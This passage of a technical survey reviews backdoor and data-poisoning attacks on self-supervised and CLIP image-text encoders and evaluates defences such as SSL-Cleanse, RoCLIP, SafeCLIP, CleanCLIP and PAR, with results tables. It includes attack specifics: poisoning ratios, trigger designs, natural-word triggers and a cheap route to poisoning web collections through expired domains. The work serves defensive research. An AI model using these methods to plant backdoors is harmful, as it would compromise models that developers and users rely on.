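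1. Run a sample of unlabelled images through the encoder and group their feature vectors into $K$ clusters.
2. For each cluster, search for the smallest trigger that moves images from other clusters into it.
3. Flag any trigger that is much smaller than the rest.
4. Train a copy of the encoder to ignore the flagged triggers.

The defender has no list of classes, so SSL-Cleanse first estimates the number of clusters, $K$. It tries many values and scores how clearly each one separates the clusters. It then averages each score with its neighbours to reduce noise and looks for the bend in the resulting curve. On ImageNet-100 this gave the right number, 100, while the same search without averaging gave 20.

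The second step describes a trigger by a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. Pasting it on an image $x$ gives $x' = (1-m)x + m\Delta$. If $f$ is the encoder and $y$ is an image from the cluster under test, the search lowers

$$\mathcal{L} = -\cos(f(y), f(x')) + \lambda |m|$$

The first term makes the altered image resemble the cluster, and the second keeps the trigger small. A pattern such as CTRL's covers the whole image and has a large mask, so SSL-Cleanse runs a second search that limits the pattern's strength, $|m\Delta|$, instead of its size.

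The third step scores each trigger by dividing the distance between its size and the median size by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. A trigger is an outlier if its score exceeds 2. Suppose five clusters need triggers of 90, 100, 105, 110 and 30 pixels. The median size is 100 and the median distance from it is 10, so the 30-pixel trigger scores 70/14.8, or 4.7, and the others all score below 1.

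The repair uses a frozen copy of the backdoored encoder as a reference. Each clean image is turned into two views, and a flagged trigger is pasted on the second view half the time. The reference encoder processes the first view, and the encoder under repair learns to give the second view the same vector, with or without the trigger. The encoder under repair starts from its old weights, which probably explains why it loses so little accuracy.

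Zheng and colleagues trained 50 backdoored ResNet-18 encoders for each combination of data, attack and training method. All the backdoors came from poisoned training data. The table gives the results as percentages, averaged over BYOL, SimCLR and MoCo v2.

| Data and attack | Backdoors detected | Success before repair | Success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SSL-Backdoor | 66 | 42.8 | 0.9 | 83.1 | 81.9 |
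| CIFAR-10, CTRL | 75 | 73.3 | 1.6 | 81.8 | 80.7 |
| ImageNet-100, SSL-Backdoor | 72 | 33.4 | 0.3 | 60.8 | 59.6 |
| ImageNet-100, CTRL | 87 | 41.9 | 0.3 | 52.3 | 50.9 |

The repair lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 1.4 points on average and left the attack success rate no higher than ordinary mistakes would produce. It also worked on other downstream tasks. When the BYOL encoder trained on CIFAR-10 was used to classify STL10 images, the repair reduced the attack success rate from 36.6% to 1.8%, though accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Detection and repair took less than half an hour on two graphics cards.

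But SSL-Cleanse can only train away triggers it has found, and the detector missed 13% to 34% of the backdoors. If the missed encoders had backdoors of average strength, the attack success rate over all backdoored encoders would be about 6% to 20% instead of the 0.3% to 1.6% in the table. Weaker backdoors are probably easier to miss, so the true figure may be lower. The detector also flagged 74 of the 600 clean encoders. If repair reduces accuracy about as much on a clean encoder, their owners would lose a little accuracy without any benefit. The detector also missed Chen and colleagues' later attack, Noisy Alignment, even on CIFAR-10. The repair was not tested on tampered weights, so it is unclear how well it would work against BadEncoder.

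### How many trusted images are enough

MIMIC used 2,000 images, or 4% of CIFAR-10, which is fewer than in any test of CompRess. But CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so this is 200 images per class, compared with 63 for CompRess with 5% of ImageNet-100. The detector in SSL-Cleanse used 10% of ImageNet-100, or about 127 images per class. With 5%, its accuracy against CTRL in BYOL encoders fell from 85% to 82%, and the same reduction on CIFAR-10 lowered it from 80% to 71%. The later repairs preserve more accuracy, but these tests don't show that they need less data for the same variety of images.

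Han and colleagues revised their study of distillation after 2024 to include newer attacks, but they still assume 5% trusted data. Zhou and colleagues' 2026 repair method also needs clean images.

The tests also make trusted data look easier to obtain than it is. The researchers took clean images from the collection the encoder was trained on, so these images closely matched the training data. Someone who downloads an encoder may not know what it was trained on, and their images may be quite different.

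Checking images by eye can also fail, because some triggers, such as CTRL's, are invisible. MIMIC may tolerate some missed images. In one test, Han and colleagues poisoned up to a quarter of the supposedly clean images, and the method still reduced the attack success rate. A poisoned image in the trusted set would be more worrying for CompRess, because the student would directly copy the teacher's response to the trigger.

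## Protecting image-text encoders during pre-training: RoCLIP and SafeCLIP

The defences described so far protect encoders that learn from images alone. Many encoders now learn from images and their captions, and an attacker can backdoor these with a much smaller share of poisoned data. RoCLIP and SafeCLIP are designed to prevent this during pre-training, without trusted data. Both stopped simple patch triggers completely in their developers' tests, but other triggers got past them in a later independent test.

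The best-known training method of this kind is OpenAI's CLIP. It trains an image encoder and a text encoder side by side, so that a picture and its own caption get similar feature vectors and a picture and the captions of other pictures get dissimilar ones. For a batch of $N$ pictures with vectors $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ and captions with vectors $t_1, \ldots, t_N$, all scaled to length 1, the loss is

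$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{x_j\cdot t_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{x_j\cdot t_k/\tau}} + \ln\frac{e^{x_j\cdot t_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{x_k\cdot t_j/\tau}}\right]$$

This is InfoNCE applied twice, once to find the right caption for each picture and once to find the right picture for each caption.

In zero-shot classification, a trained CLIP model classifies pictures without a downstream classifier. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model chooses the class whose caption is most similar to the picture. Researchers usually report zero-shot accuracy alongside linear-probe accuracy.

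### Why captions make poisoning easier

To backdoor CLIP, an attacker pastes the trigger on unrelated pictures and gives them captions that name the target class. The pictures need no reference object, so the attack doesn't rely on cropping to separate one from the trigger, and localised cropping can't prevent it. In the earlier CorruptEncoder example, only about one pair of views in 22 from a poisoned picture helped the attacker. With a poisoned caption, nearly every pass over the picture helps, as long as the trigger is visible.

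Carlini and Terzis (2021) were the first to test such attacks, in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images, and put a 16 × 16-pixel checkerboard in the upper left corner of each poisoned image. Poisoning 300 images (0.01% of the data) gave an attack success rate of about 50% in zero-shot classification. The image-only attacks described earlier mostly used poisoning ratios of 0.5% or 1%.

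Making the model misclassify one particular picture took even fewer poisoned pairs. Three among the 3 million were enough in 40% of trials, and 15 among 15 million in another collection were enough in 20%.

Varying the captions helps the attacker. Training can match a poisoned image with its caption by moving either vector, and if all the captions were the same, it could just move that one caption's vector. With many different captions, it is easier to change how the image encoder treats the trigger, which is what the attacker wants.

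In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) later measured a 100% success rate at the same 0.01% ratio, using the 2.3 million Conceptual Captions pairs that were still online. The captions may explain the difference, since Carlini and Terzis took theirs from the training data, while Huang and colleagues used stock phrases like those in the zero-shot test.

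### RoCLIP: borrowing another picture's caption

RoCLIP breaks the link between a poisoned picture and its caption by regularly giving the picture a different caption. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, describe the following procedure:

1. Fill a pool with the vectors of random captions, about 2% as many as there are training pairs.
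2. Alter each picture by cropping, mirroring, recolouring and blurring, and each caption by replacing, swapping or deleting words.
3. In every third epoch, match each picture with the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own.
4. Add the captions of each new batch to the pool and drop the oldest ones.
5. In the other epochs, match each picture with its own caption as usual.

Suppose the attacker captions a photograph of a deer "a truck on the road". Early in training, the photograph's vector is still closer to captions about deer or forests than to captions about trucks, so the photograph gets a deer or forest caption from the pool. A clean photograph of a deer also gets a caption about deer, which is nearly as useful as its own.

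However, the encoder still trains on the poisoned captions in two epochs out of three. Yang and colleagues argue that the attack fails unless the encoder trains on them consistently, but in their later paper on SafeCLIP they write that a single pass can be enough for the attack to succeed.

In a test on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, 150 of them with a trigger patch in the upper left corner, RoCLIP reduced the attack success rate from 78% to 0%. Attacks on 16 particular pictures succeeded 15 times without the defence and twice with it. Average linear-probe accuracy over ten downstream tasks rose from 48.8% to 54.7%, but average zero-shot accuracy fell from 10.4% to 9.3%. The zero-shot loss was larger on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 9.6% to 6.6%.

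The gain in linear-probe accuracy comes from altering the pictures and captions. In a smaller experiment with 100,000 pairs, Yang and colleagues tested the two parts of the method separately. The table shows linear-probe accuracy on two tasks and the attack success rate, all as percentages.

| Training on poisoned data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 62.1 | 37.4 | 42.3 |
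| Caption pool only | 60.1 | 36.5 | 0.7 |
| Alterations only | 72.9 | 48.4 | 0.3 |
| Both (RoCLIP) | 67.1 | 39.6 | 0.0 |

For a developer who already alters pictures and captions, adding the pool would give almost no extra protection against this trigger and would lower accuracy by 5.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.8 on CIFAR-100. The pool helped more against attacks on particular pictures, which succeeded 12.5% of the time with alterations alone and never with the full method.

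Cropping can therefore still matter for image-text encoders, but for a different reason. Random crops often cut off a corner of the image, which removes any trigger placed there. An attacker could presumably avoid this by placing the trigger in the middle.

Yang and colleagues used the pool in every second epoch to defend against larger amounts of poison. No attack on a particular picture succeeded at a poisoning ratio of 0.5%, and two out of 16 succeeded at 1%. This setting lowered zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 34.9% to 21.3%.

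### SafeCLIP: matching only the pairs that look safe

While working on RoCLIP, Yang and colleagues also tried the simpler method of training for one epoch and then discarding the pairs whose picture and caption fit worst. At a poisoning ratio of 0.1%, a threshold that removed three quarters of the poisoned pairs would also have removed 98% of the clean ones. At 0.005%, it removed only 16% of the clean pairs, but attacks on particular pictures still succeeded more than half the time. Many poisoned pairs apparently look normal after one epoch of ordinary training.

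SafeCLIP, from Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, sorts the pairs before the encoder can learn the poisoned captions.

1. For five epochs, train the image encoder only on images and the text encoder only on captions.
2. Train once on all the pairs with the CLIP loss, at a hundredth of the normal learning rate.
3. Measure how similar each picture is to its caption, and put the pairs that fit best into a safe set.
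4. Use the CLIP loss only on the safe set. Continue to train on the remaining pictures and captions separately.
5. After each epoch, measure the similarities again and let the safe set grow by 1% of the data.

SafeCLIP's first step groups a photograph of a cat with other cats and a caption about planes with other captions about planes. It also replaces one of the two views with its nearest neighbour from a pool, so that pictures sharing a trigger do not cluster together. The gentle second step links large groups of pictures to the matching groups of captions, while a cat with a plane caption remains a poor fit.

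The third step describes the similarities with two overlapping bell curves, as DIFT does with distances. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the shares of the pairs in the two curves, and let $f_1(c)$ and $f_2(c)$ be the heights of the curves at similarity $c$. The probability that a pair belongs to the curve with the higher similarities is

$$p(c) = \frac{w_1 f_1(c)}{w_1 f_1(c) + w_2 f_2(c)}$$

and the pair is safe if $p(c)$ exceeds 0.9. Suppose the curves are equally large, with centres at 0.5 and 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A pair with similarity 0.45 has a probability of 0.95 and counts as safe. One with similarity 0.40 has a probability of 0.82 and does not.

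Such a strict threshold leaves few pairs to match at first. On the million-pair set, the safe set held 11% of the pairs after the warm-up, and about one in 270,000 of these was poisoned, compared with one in 2,000 in the full set. With a threshold of 0.5, the safe set would have been four times as large and its share of poisoned pairs 17 times as high.

The warm-up must be neither too short nor too long. When Yang and colleagues skipped the second step, 12.3% of the poisoned pairs ended up in the safe set. With one gentle pass the share was 0.09%, and with two it was 6.8%.

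The SafeCLIP paper tests the defence on four datasets, with poisoning ratios of 0.05% for the patch attack and the attacks on single images, and 0.15% for the others. "Blended" lays a faint picture over the whole image, and "WaNet" warps the image slightly. Each arrow goes from the attack success rate without a defence to the rate with SafeCLIP, in per cent.

| Pre-training data | Patch | Blended | WaNet | Single pictures |
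|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions, 3 million pairs | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0.3 | 96 → 0 | 93.8 → 0 |
| Conceptual Captions, 1 million pairs | 100 → 0 | 99.3 → 0 | 96.3 → 0 | 93.8 → 0 |
| MSCOCO | 31.0 → 0 | 95.3 → 2 | 7.6 → 0 | 62.5 → 0 |
| Visual Genome | 1.3 → 0 | 90.3 → 5 | 18.6 → 0 | 62.5 → 0 |

RoCLIP did about as well in the same tests, except on Visual Genome, where attack success rates were still 9.6% for the blended trigger and 37.5% for single pictures.

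The methods differed mainly in accuracy. On the 3 million pairs, SafeCLIP raised average zero-shot accuracy over ten tasks by 0.9 points and linear-probe accuracy by 0.5, while RoCLIP lowered them by 9.7 and 8.3 points. The comparison puts RoCLIP at a disadvantage because it used the pool every second epoch and trained for only 24 epochs, half as long as the other two. Yang and colleagues kept RoCLIP's training short because the attacks began to succeed again when it trained for longer.

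SafeCLIP's small average gain also includes some losses. Zero-shot accuracy rose by 6.5 points on CIFAR-10 but fell by 1.2 on ImageNet and 1.9 on a dataset of food images. SafeCLIP augments the images in its safe set and adds image-only training, both of which tend to improve CLIP anyway. A fairer baseline would include both additions without sorting the data, and would probably score higher than plain CLIP.

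SafeCLIP's warm-up and repeated sorting lengthen training by about 30%, compared with about 6% for RoCLIP. The sorting fails when too much of the data is poisoned. At a poisoning ratio of 0.5%, Yang and colleagues could no longer separate most of the poisoned pairs after the warm-up, although a patch attack at that ratio still failed on MSCOCO.

Training on images alone could also expose the encoder to attacks that work without captions. To test this, Yang and colleagues added a trigger to pictures of the target class and kept their correct captions, much as SSL-Backdoor does. The attack never succeeded, even at 0.15%. They did not test CTRL's image-wide pattern or CorruptEncoder's layouts, which work differently.

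### Filtering the pairs by density

Huang and colleagues instead look for poisoned pairs after one complete training run, delete the suspected pairs and train again. They flag images whose neighbours are unusually far away, the opposite of DIFT, which flags images whose neighbours are unusually close. Both rules can work because the poison is so rare in this setting. Huang and colleagues compare each image with a random batch of about 2,000 pairs, and at a poisoning ratio of 0.01%, four out of five such batches contain no poison. A poisoned image is therefore rarely compared with another poisoned image, and the clean images in the batch are far from it.

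Let $d_k(x)$ be the distance from image $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, with $k = 16$. The basic score compares this distance with the same distance for each of the neighbours $o_1, \ldots, o_k$:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{d_k(x)}{d_k(o_i)}$$

If a poisoned image is 0.9 away from its 16th-nearest neighbour, and each of its neighbours is 0.6 away from its own 16th-nearest neighbour, the score is 1.5. An image in an evenly filled region scores about 1. For the filter, Huang and colleagues used a refinement called DAO, which raises each ratio to a power that depends on how many dimensions the data fills locally.

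Scoring the 2.3 million pairs took about 15 minutes on four A100 graphics processors, not counting the first training run. That run took around 100 processor-hours, or roughly a day on the same four processors, and the second run takes about as long.

At a threshold that catches 95% of the poisoned pairs, the filter wrongly flags 0.3% of clean pairs when the trigger is a patch and 0.03% when it is blended into the image. Because poison is so rare, the 0.3% rate means flagging about 6,400 clean pairs along with some 220 poisoned ones, a precision of roughly 3%. The false alarm rate rises to 11.5% when the patch is added to images whose captions already name the target, because these pairs have correct captions and are harder to detect.

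The rates come from a ResNet-50. With a ViT-B/16, the filter wrongly flagged 30% of clean pairs when the trigger was a patch and 72% when it was blended. Huang and colleagues therefore advise searching with a ResNet-50, whichever encoder the developer wants to train afterwards.

The researchers removed the highest-scoring 10% of pairs and trained again, because a defender doesn't know where the right threshold lies. They also re-tested RoCLIP and SafeCLIP on the same data. The table gives attack success rates and, in the last row, the range of zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, all in per cent. The last column shows the results when the second training run also used a separate loss for images and captions with nearest neighbours, similar to SafeCLIP's.

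| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Filter | Filter and extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Patch with correct captions | 95.0 | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Colour filter | 78.7 | 14.6 | 54.5 | 9.6 | 0.3 |
| WaNet | 83.8 | 13.4 | 9.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Blended | 75.9 | 51.4 | 53.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7 | 13.9 | 30.9 | 15.0 | 0.2 |
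| Single picture | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| *Accuracy* | 16.2–17.1 | 12.2–15.2 | 16.7–17.6 | 15.8–16.7 | 17.4–17.7 |

SafeCLIP again did not reduce accuracy, but it stopped only the patch completely. The blended trigger still succeeded 53.6% of the time, whereas Yang and colleagues had reported 0.3% for a blended trigger on the same collection. The two groups blended in different pictures and chose the captions differently, and either difference might affect how well SafeCLIP sorts the pairs. When Huang and colleagues used SafeCLIP's own sorting as a detector, it ranked a poisoned pair above a clean one 83% of the time for the patch but only 57% for the blended trigger, compared with 50% for guessing.

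The failure against the single picture is weaker evidence because it comes from one picture with about 230 poisoned captions, whereas Yang and colleagues averaged results over 16 pictures with fewer than 100 each.

In Huang and colleagues' tests, filtering changed zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by between −1.0 and +0.5 points, but linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.6 to 2.6 points with all eight kinds of trigger. Their conclusion that filtering does not affect the model's performance is therefore slightly too generous.

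The loss is still small for a filter that deletes a tenth of the data, partly because some of that data is useless. Many links in Conceptual Captions now lead to a picture that reads "this image is no longer available", but the pairs keep their original captions. Removing 1% of the pairs was enough to stop the patch, and 5% was enough for most other triggers, so the filter could delete fewer pairs and keep more of the clean data.

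The filter also found what looks like an unintentional backdoor. Nearly identical pictures of a birthday cake appear 798 times in the collection with the same caption. Huang and colleagues reconstructed a trigger from them, and it made the model match 92% of ImageNet test pictures to that caption. On a public model trained by other developers on a larger collection, a trigger found the same way worked 99% of the time. For comparison, they searched twice for a trigger for a great white shark, and those triggers worked 45% and 13% of the time. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the cake search started from a picture of the cake and the shark searches started from random noise.

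### Poisoned pairs that fit together

SafeCLIP's sorting assumes that a poisoned picture and its caption do not match. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that avoids this mismatch. The trigger is an ordinary word in a user's request. In a shop's search engine, for example, every request that contains "T-shirt" could bring up the product the attacker wants to sell.

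In one test, the trigger was the word "tank" and the target was a picture of a similar garment. Under a clean CLIP model, the image-text similarity scores of poisoned and clean pairs largely overlapped, so a similarity threshold would have to let most of the poison through or discard much of the clean data. SafeCLIP would probably do no better on such pairs, because the model it has after warm-up measures similarity less accurately than a clean one.

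The result does not transfer directly to pre-training, because the attacker here poisons the data for fine-tuning a finished model and has access to the fine-tuning. The choice of trigger word and target also favoured the attacker. Other tests used "red" or "flower" as the trigger and a Hello Kitty picture as the target, which would probably fit less well. The tests did not include density filtering. It might do better than a similarity threshold because it does not depend on whether picture and text agree, though its higher error rate on correctly captioned pictures is a reason for doubt. Counting repeated targets might also reveal the attack, since all the poisoned examples point to the same picture.

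### From a few million pairs to the web

None of these researchers trained a defended model on more than 3 million pairs, while OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million. Attacks seem to carry over to larger collections fairly well. Carlini and Terzis found 15 million pairs not much harder to poison than 3 million. If the ratio of 0.01% holds, an attacker would need 40,000 poisoned images for a collection of 400 million. Web collections are usually lists of links, so an attacker can poison them by buying expired domains and replacing the images behind the links. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate of $10 for poisoning 0.01% of a web-scale collection this way and $10,000 for 0.1%.

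Density filtering has been tested at the largest scale of the three. On a collection of 12 million pairs, the basic score ranked a poisoned image above a clean one 99.5% of the time for the patch, about the same as on the smaller set. For the patch with correct captions, the figure fell from 97.1% to 89.7%. Huang and colleagues did not retrain on the filtered larger collection, so the effect on accuracy at that size is unknown. The first training run, which produces a model used only for filtering, took 400 processor-hours for 12 million pairs. At the same rate, 400 million pairs would take about 13,000 processor-hours.

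For SafeCLIP, the larger problem may be the number of epochs. Its safe set started at 18% of the 3 million pairs and grew by one percentage point per epoch, so a developer who passes over a huge collection only a few times would never train the encoder to match most pictures with their captions. Faster growth would solve this but, as Yang and colleagues note, would let in more poison. More data seems to help the initial sorting find safe pairs, since the safe set was 6% of the data with 100,000 pairs and 11% with a million. But the share of poison in the safe set was somewhat higher with 3 million pairs than with one million.

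RoCLIP's pool would also have to grow. Two per cent of 400 million is 8 million captions, which the method would have to search for the nearest match to every picture in a batch. Yang and colleagues measured almost no slowdown, but their largest pool in that test held about 22,000 captions. A smaller pool would be faster to search. In their tests, it stopped the attacks just as well but lowered accuracy, because fewer pictures were matched with a fitting caption.

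The accuracy figures are the results least certain to hold for stronger models. Models that classify 17% of ImageNet pictures correctly without labels have learned far less than the image-text models that people use. A defence that doesn't lower the accuracy of such a weak model might still remove the rare pictures and unusual captions that a stronger model would learn from.

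## Repairing image-text encoders by fine-tuning: CleanCLIP and its successors

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP work only during pre-training, so they can't help a developer who downloads a finished CLIP model. The usual repair is to fine-tune the model on image-text pairs known to be clean. CleanCLIP, the usual baseline for later repairs, cut the success rate of a simple patch attack from 99.9% to 10.5% and lowered zero-shot accuracy by one point. It did much worse against other triggers. The result also depends on how much fine-tuning changes the model, which a developer controls mainly through the learning rate (the size of each training step).

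### Matching pictures with captions and with themselves

*CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes the model to minimise $\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{view}}$, with both weights normally set to 1. The caption loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}$, is the ordinary CLIP loss, which matches each image with its own caption. The view loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{view}}$, applies InfoNCE separately to images and captions, matching each one with an altered version of itself.

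The caption loss alone changes a backdoored model little, because the model already matches clean pairs well. No clean picture contains the trigger, so training never corrects the model's response to it. The view loss is a new task for the model, so it forces larger changes. Bansal and colleagues argue that it weakens the backdoor because it trains each encoder separately, while the backdoor is a link between the two. The caption loss preserves the useful links by repeating them on clean pairs, but those pairs don't repeat the link between the trigger and the target caption.

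They tested this on a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, pre-trained on 3 million pairs from Conceptual Captions, 1,500 of them poisoned. Fine-tuning used 100,000 clean pairs for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001. The table gives success rates for four attacks and the range of zero-shot ImageNet accuracy, in per cent.

| Fine-tuning | Patch | Blended | WaNet | Patch with correct captions | Accuracy |
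|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 83.6 | 18.3–19.3 |
| Caption loss only | 99.8 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 70.1 | 17.8–18.5 |
| View loss only | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 11.1–13.4 |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.5 | 9.8 | 0.1 | 11.1 | 18.1–19.0 |

The view loss alone removed the backdoors but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third, because the two encoders became less aligned with each other. With both losses, accuracy fell by at most one percentage point.

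Pre-training on the poisoned data with both losses did not stop the attacks. Three of the four still succeeded at least 88% of the time, presumably because the poisoned pairs kept reinforcing the link. CleanCLIP might also do little to repair a model pre-trained with a view loss, because the model has already learned that task. The models in the table had all been pre-trained with the caption loss alone.

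### Clean data and training steps

When CleanCLIP used 10,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the patch attack still succeeded 53.0% of the time, and with 50,000 pairs it succeeded 50.3%. WaNet's success rate stayed below 1% with any of these amounts. Bansal and colleagues conclude that backdoors triggered by visible patches are harder to remove than those whose triggers spread over the whole picture. But if every run lasted ten epochs, the largest dataset also meant ten times as many training steps as the smallest, and the extra steps may matter as much as the extra pairs.

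Fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pairs from other datasets also weakened the four attacks. Their average success rate fell to 9.8% with MSCOCO and 6.9% with SBU Captions, but accuracy dropped from 18.9% to 15.1%. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the drop came from a mismatch between these pairs and the pre-training data. But they also used a learning rate of 0.0005 in this test, fifty times the usual one, which could explain the drop equally well.

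The CleanCLIP paper also tested the defence on OpenAI's CLIP model, after poisoning it through fine-tuning on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. Fine-tuning with CleanCLIP on 250,000 clean pairs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ reduced the attack success rate from 94.6% to 17.0% and lowered accuracy from 58.4% to 57.0%.

A developer with labelled images can instead fine-tune the image encoder as an ordinary classifier. Fine-tuning on 50,000 labelled ImageNet images at a learning rate of 0.0001 reduced the success rates of the four attacks to at most 0.2%. Accuracy rose to about 41%, but this isn't comparable with the zero-shot figures because the model had been trained on labels for the test classes.

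### Stripes, triangles and text

In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) found that triggers with a regular structure often survive CleanCLIP. They poisoned OpenAI's CLIP using 400,000 image-text pairs, 2,000 of which carried the backdoor, then tried to repair it with 250,000 clean pairs. CleanCLIP lowered the success rate of a random-noise patch to 14.5%, but a patch of coloured stripes still succeeded 62.3% of the time.

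Their explanation is that the strong alterations CleanCLIP applies to pictures disrupt noise but leave stripes recognisable. Adding stripes to the alterations cut the success rate of attacks using a striped overlay from 61.8% to 0.1%, but only from 42.4% to 34.6% for attacks using an overlay of the word "Watermarked". A defender would therefore have to guess which kind of trigger to include in the alterations.

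Raising $\lambda_2$, the weight of the view loss, didn't help against the striped patch either. Singh and colleagues raised it as high as 1,000, and the attack's success rate hardly changed, although accuracy fell. Bansal and colleagues had found that the success rate of a blended trigger fell steadily as they raised $\lambda_2$ from 0.5 to 8.

The view loss evidently helps against some triggers and not others, so they go too far in inferring that CleanCLIP removes backdoors only by damaging the original model and that the view loss contributes nothing. In the first table, adding the view loss reduced the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 10.5% at the same learning rate and with the same data. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) later made the same comparison in *GARD*, using an OpenAI model with a ViT-B/32 image encoder. The caption loss alone left a blended trigger with a success rate of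 75.7%, and adding the view loss reduced this to 0.1%.

### How the learning rate changes the result

Singh and colleagues tried several CleanCLIP settings against the striped patch. Learning rates are in millionths, and accuracy and attack success are in per cent.

| Learning rate | Epochs | Batch size | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | – | 57.6 | 99.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 256 | 55.5 | 89.1 |
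| 20 | 5 | 512 | 54.6 | 79.3 |
| 20 | 5 | 256 | 53.0 | 62.3 |
| 20 | 10 | 256 | 49.7 | 33.0 |
| 30 | 5 | 256 | 49.8 | 16.8 |

Stronger fine-tuning removed more of the backdoor but also lowered accuracy more. The gentlest setting lowered accuracy by 2.1 points and left the attack almost intact, while the most effective one lowered it by 7.8 points. The last two rows have nearly the same accuracy, but larger steps removed more of the backdoor than longer training did. These may be single runs, but the result suggests that how far the model moves from its poisoned state matters.

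As with localised cropping, a developer can measure only the accuracy, and will normally choose the settings that preserve it. Singh and colleagues could also measure the attack's success rate, and they used both measurements to choose a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for their comparisons.

The fine-tuning strength needed to remove a backdoor probably also depends on how the attacker planted it. Bansal and colleagues poisoned and repaired OpenAI's model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Singh and colleagues poisoned their model at 10⁻⁵, and repair at that rate achieved little, although their trigger was also harder to remove. When Wang and colleagues planted a blended trigger in a ResNet-50 at 10⁻⁶, fine-tuning with the caption loss alone, at 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ and on 500,000 clean pairs, cut the attack's success rate from 99.2% to 0.2%. The same loss had failed completely against a blended trigger that the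 model had learned during 64 epochs of pre-training. Tests that add a backdoor to a finished model may therefore make repair look easier than it would be after poisoned pre-training.

### PAR: moving away from the poisoned model

Singh and colleagues' own method, PAR (Perturb and Recover), pushes the model away from its poisoned state directly and does not rely on strong alterations. It keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model for comparison. If $x_j$ is the current vector of picture $j$ and $x_j^{\text{old}}$ the frozen model's vector, both of length 1, the average squared distance between them over a batch of $N$ pictures is

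$$S_x = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert x_j - x_j^{\text{old}}\rVert^2 = 2 - \frac{2}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} x_j\cdot x_j^{\text{old}}$$

and $S_t$ is the same quantity for captions. PAR lowers

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(S_x + S_t\right)$$

but drops $S_x$ or $S_t$ from the formula whenever it exceeds a threshold, normally 2.15. Early in training, the model lowers the loss mainly by moving its vectors away from the old ones, and its ability to match clean pairs gets worse. Once the vectors are far enough away, only the CLIP loss remains and accuracy recovers. If the vectors drift back, the push resumes.

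A threshold of 2.15 corresponds to an average cosine similarity of about −0.08, so the new vectors are on average slightly more than a right angle from the old ones. This change is large enough that a developer would have to retrain any classifier already built on the old vectors.

Distance alone doesn't guarantee that the backdoor disappears. If both encoders reversed the sign of every number in their vectors, $S_x$ and $S_t$ would reach their maximum of 4, but every similarity between pictures and captions would stay the same, including the one between the trigger and its target. PAR presumably works because fine-tuning doesn't reach a solution like this. It disrupts the model's links and then rebuilds only those that the clean pairs support.

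PAR's learning rate started at 3 × 10⁻⁵, fell to 3 × 10⁻⁶ over five epochs, and then fell to almost zero over another five. The table compares PAR with CleanCLIP on the ResNet-50 model, with results in per cent. In BadCLIP, the attacker uses access to the model to optimise the patch.

| Trigger | Success: before | Success: CleanCLIP | Success: PAR | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: CleanCLIP | Accuracy: PAR |
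|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2 | 14.5 | 6.3 | 57.5 | 53.0 | 53.3 |
| Striped patch | 99.8 | 62.3 | 42.4 | 57.6 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| Noise overlay | 99.4 | 19.5 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 53.4 | 53.6 |
| Striped overlay | 95.6 | 61.8 | 0.1 | 57.6 | 53.1 | 53.5 |
| Triangles | 85.7 | 48.7 | 10.3 | 57.4 | 52.9 | 52.9 |
| Text | 95.6 | 42.4 | 18.1 | 56.9 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| WaNet | 99.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 52.9 | 54.4 |
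| BadCLIP | 98.8 | 40.1 | 30.4 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 |

Singh and colleagues deliberately made the accuracies similar by setting PAR's threshold so that PAR matched CleanCLIP's accuracy on the striped patch, then keeping that threshold for the other attacks. With this setting, PAR lost 3.3 to 5.2 points of accuracy and removed more of the backdoor than CleanCLIP in every case except WaNet, where both removed it completely. Part of this advantage could come from PAR's higher starting learning rate, but they report that PAR also did better with CleanCLIP's schedule. A higher threshold removes more of the remaining backdoor but lowers accuracy a little more.

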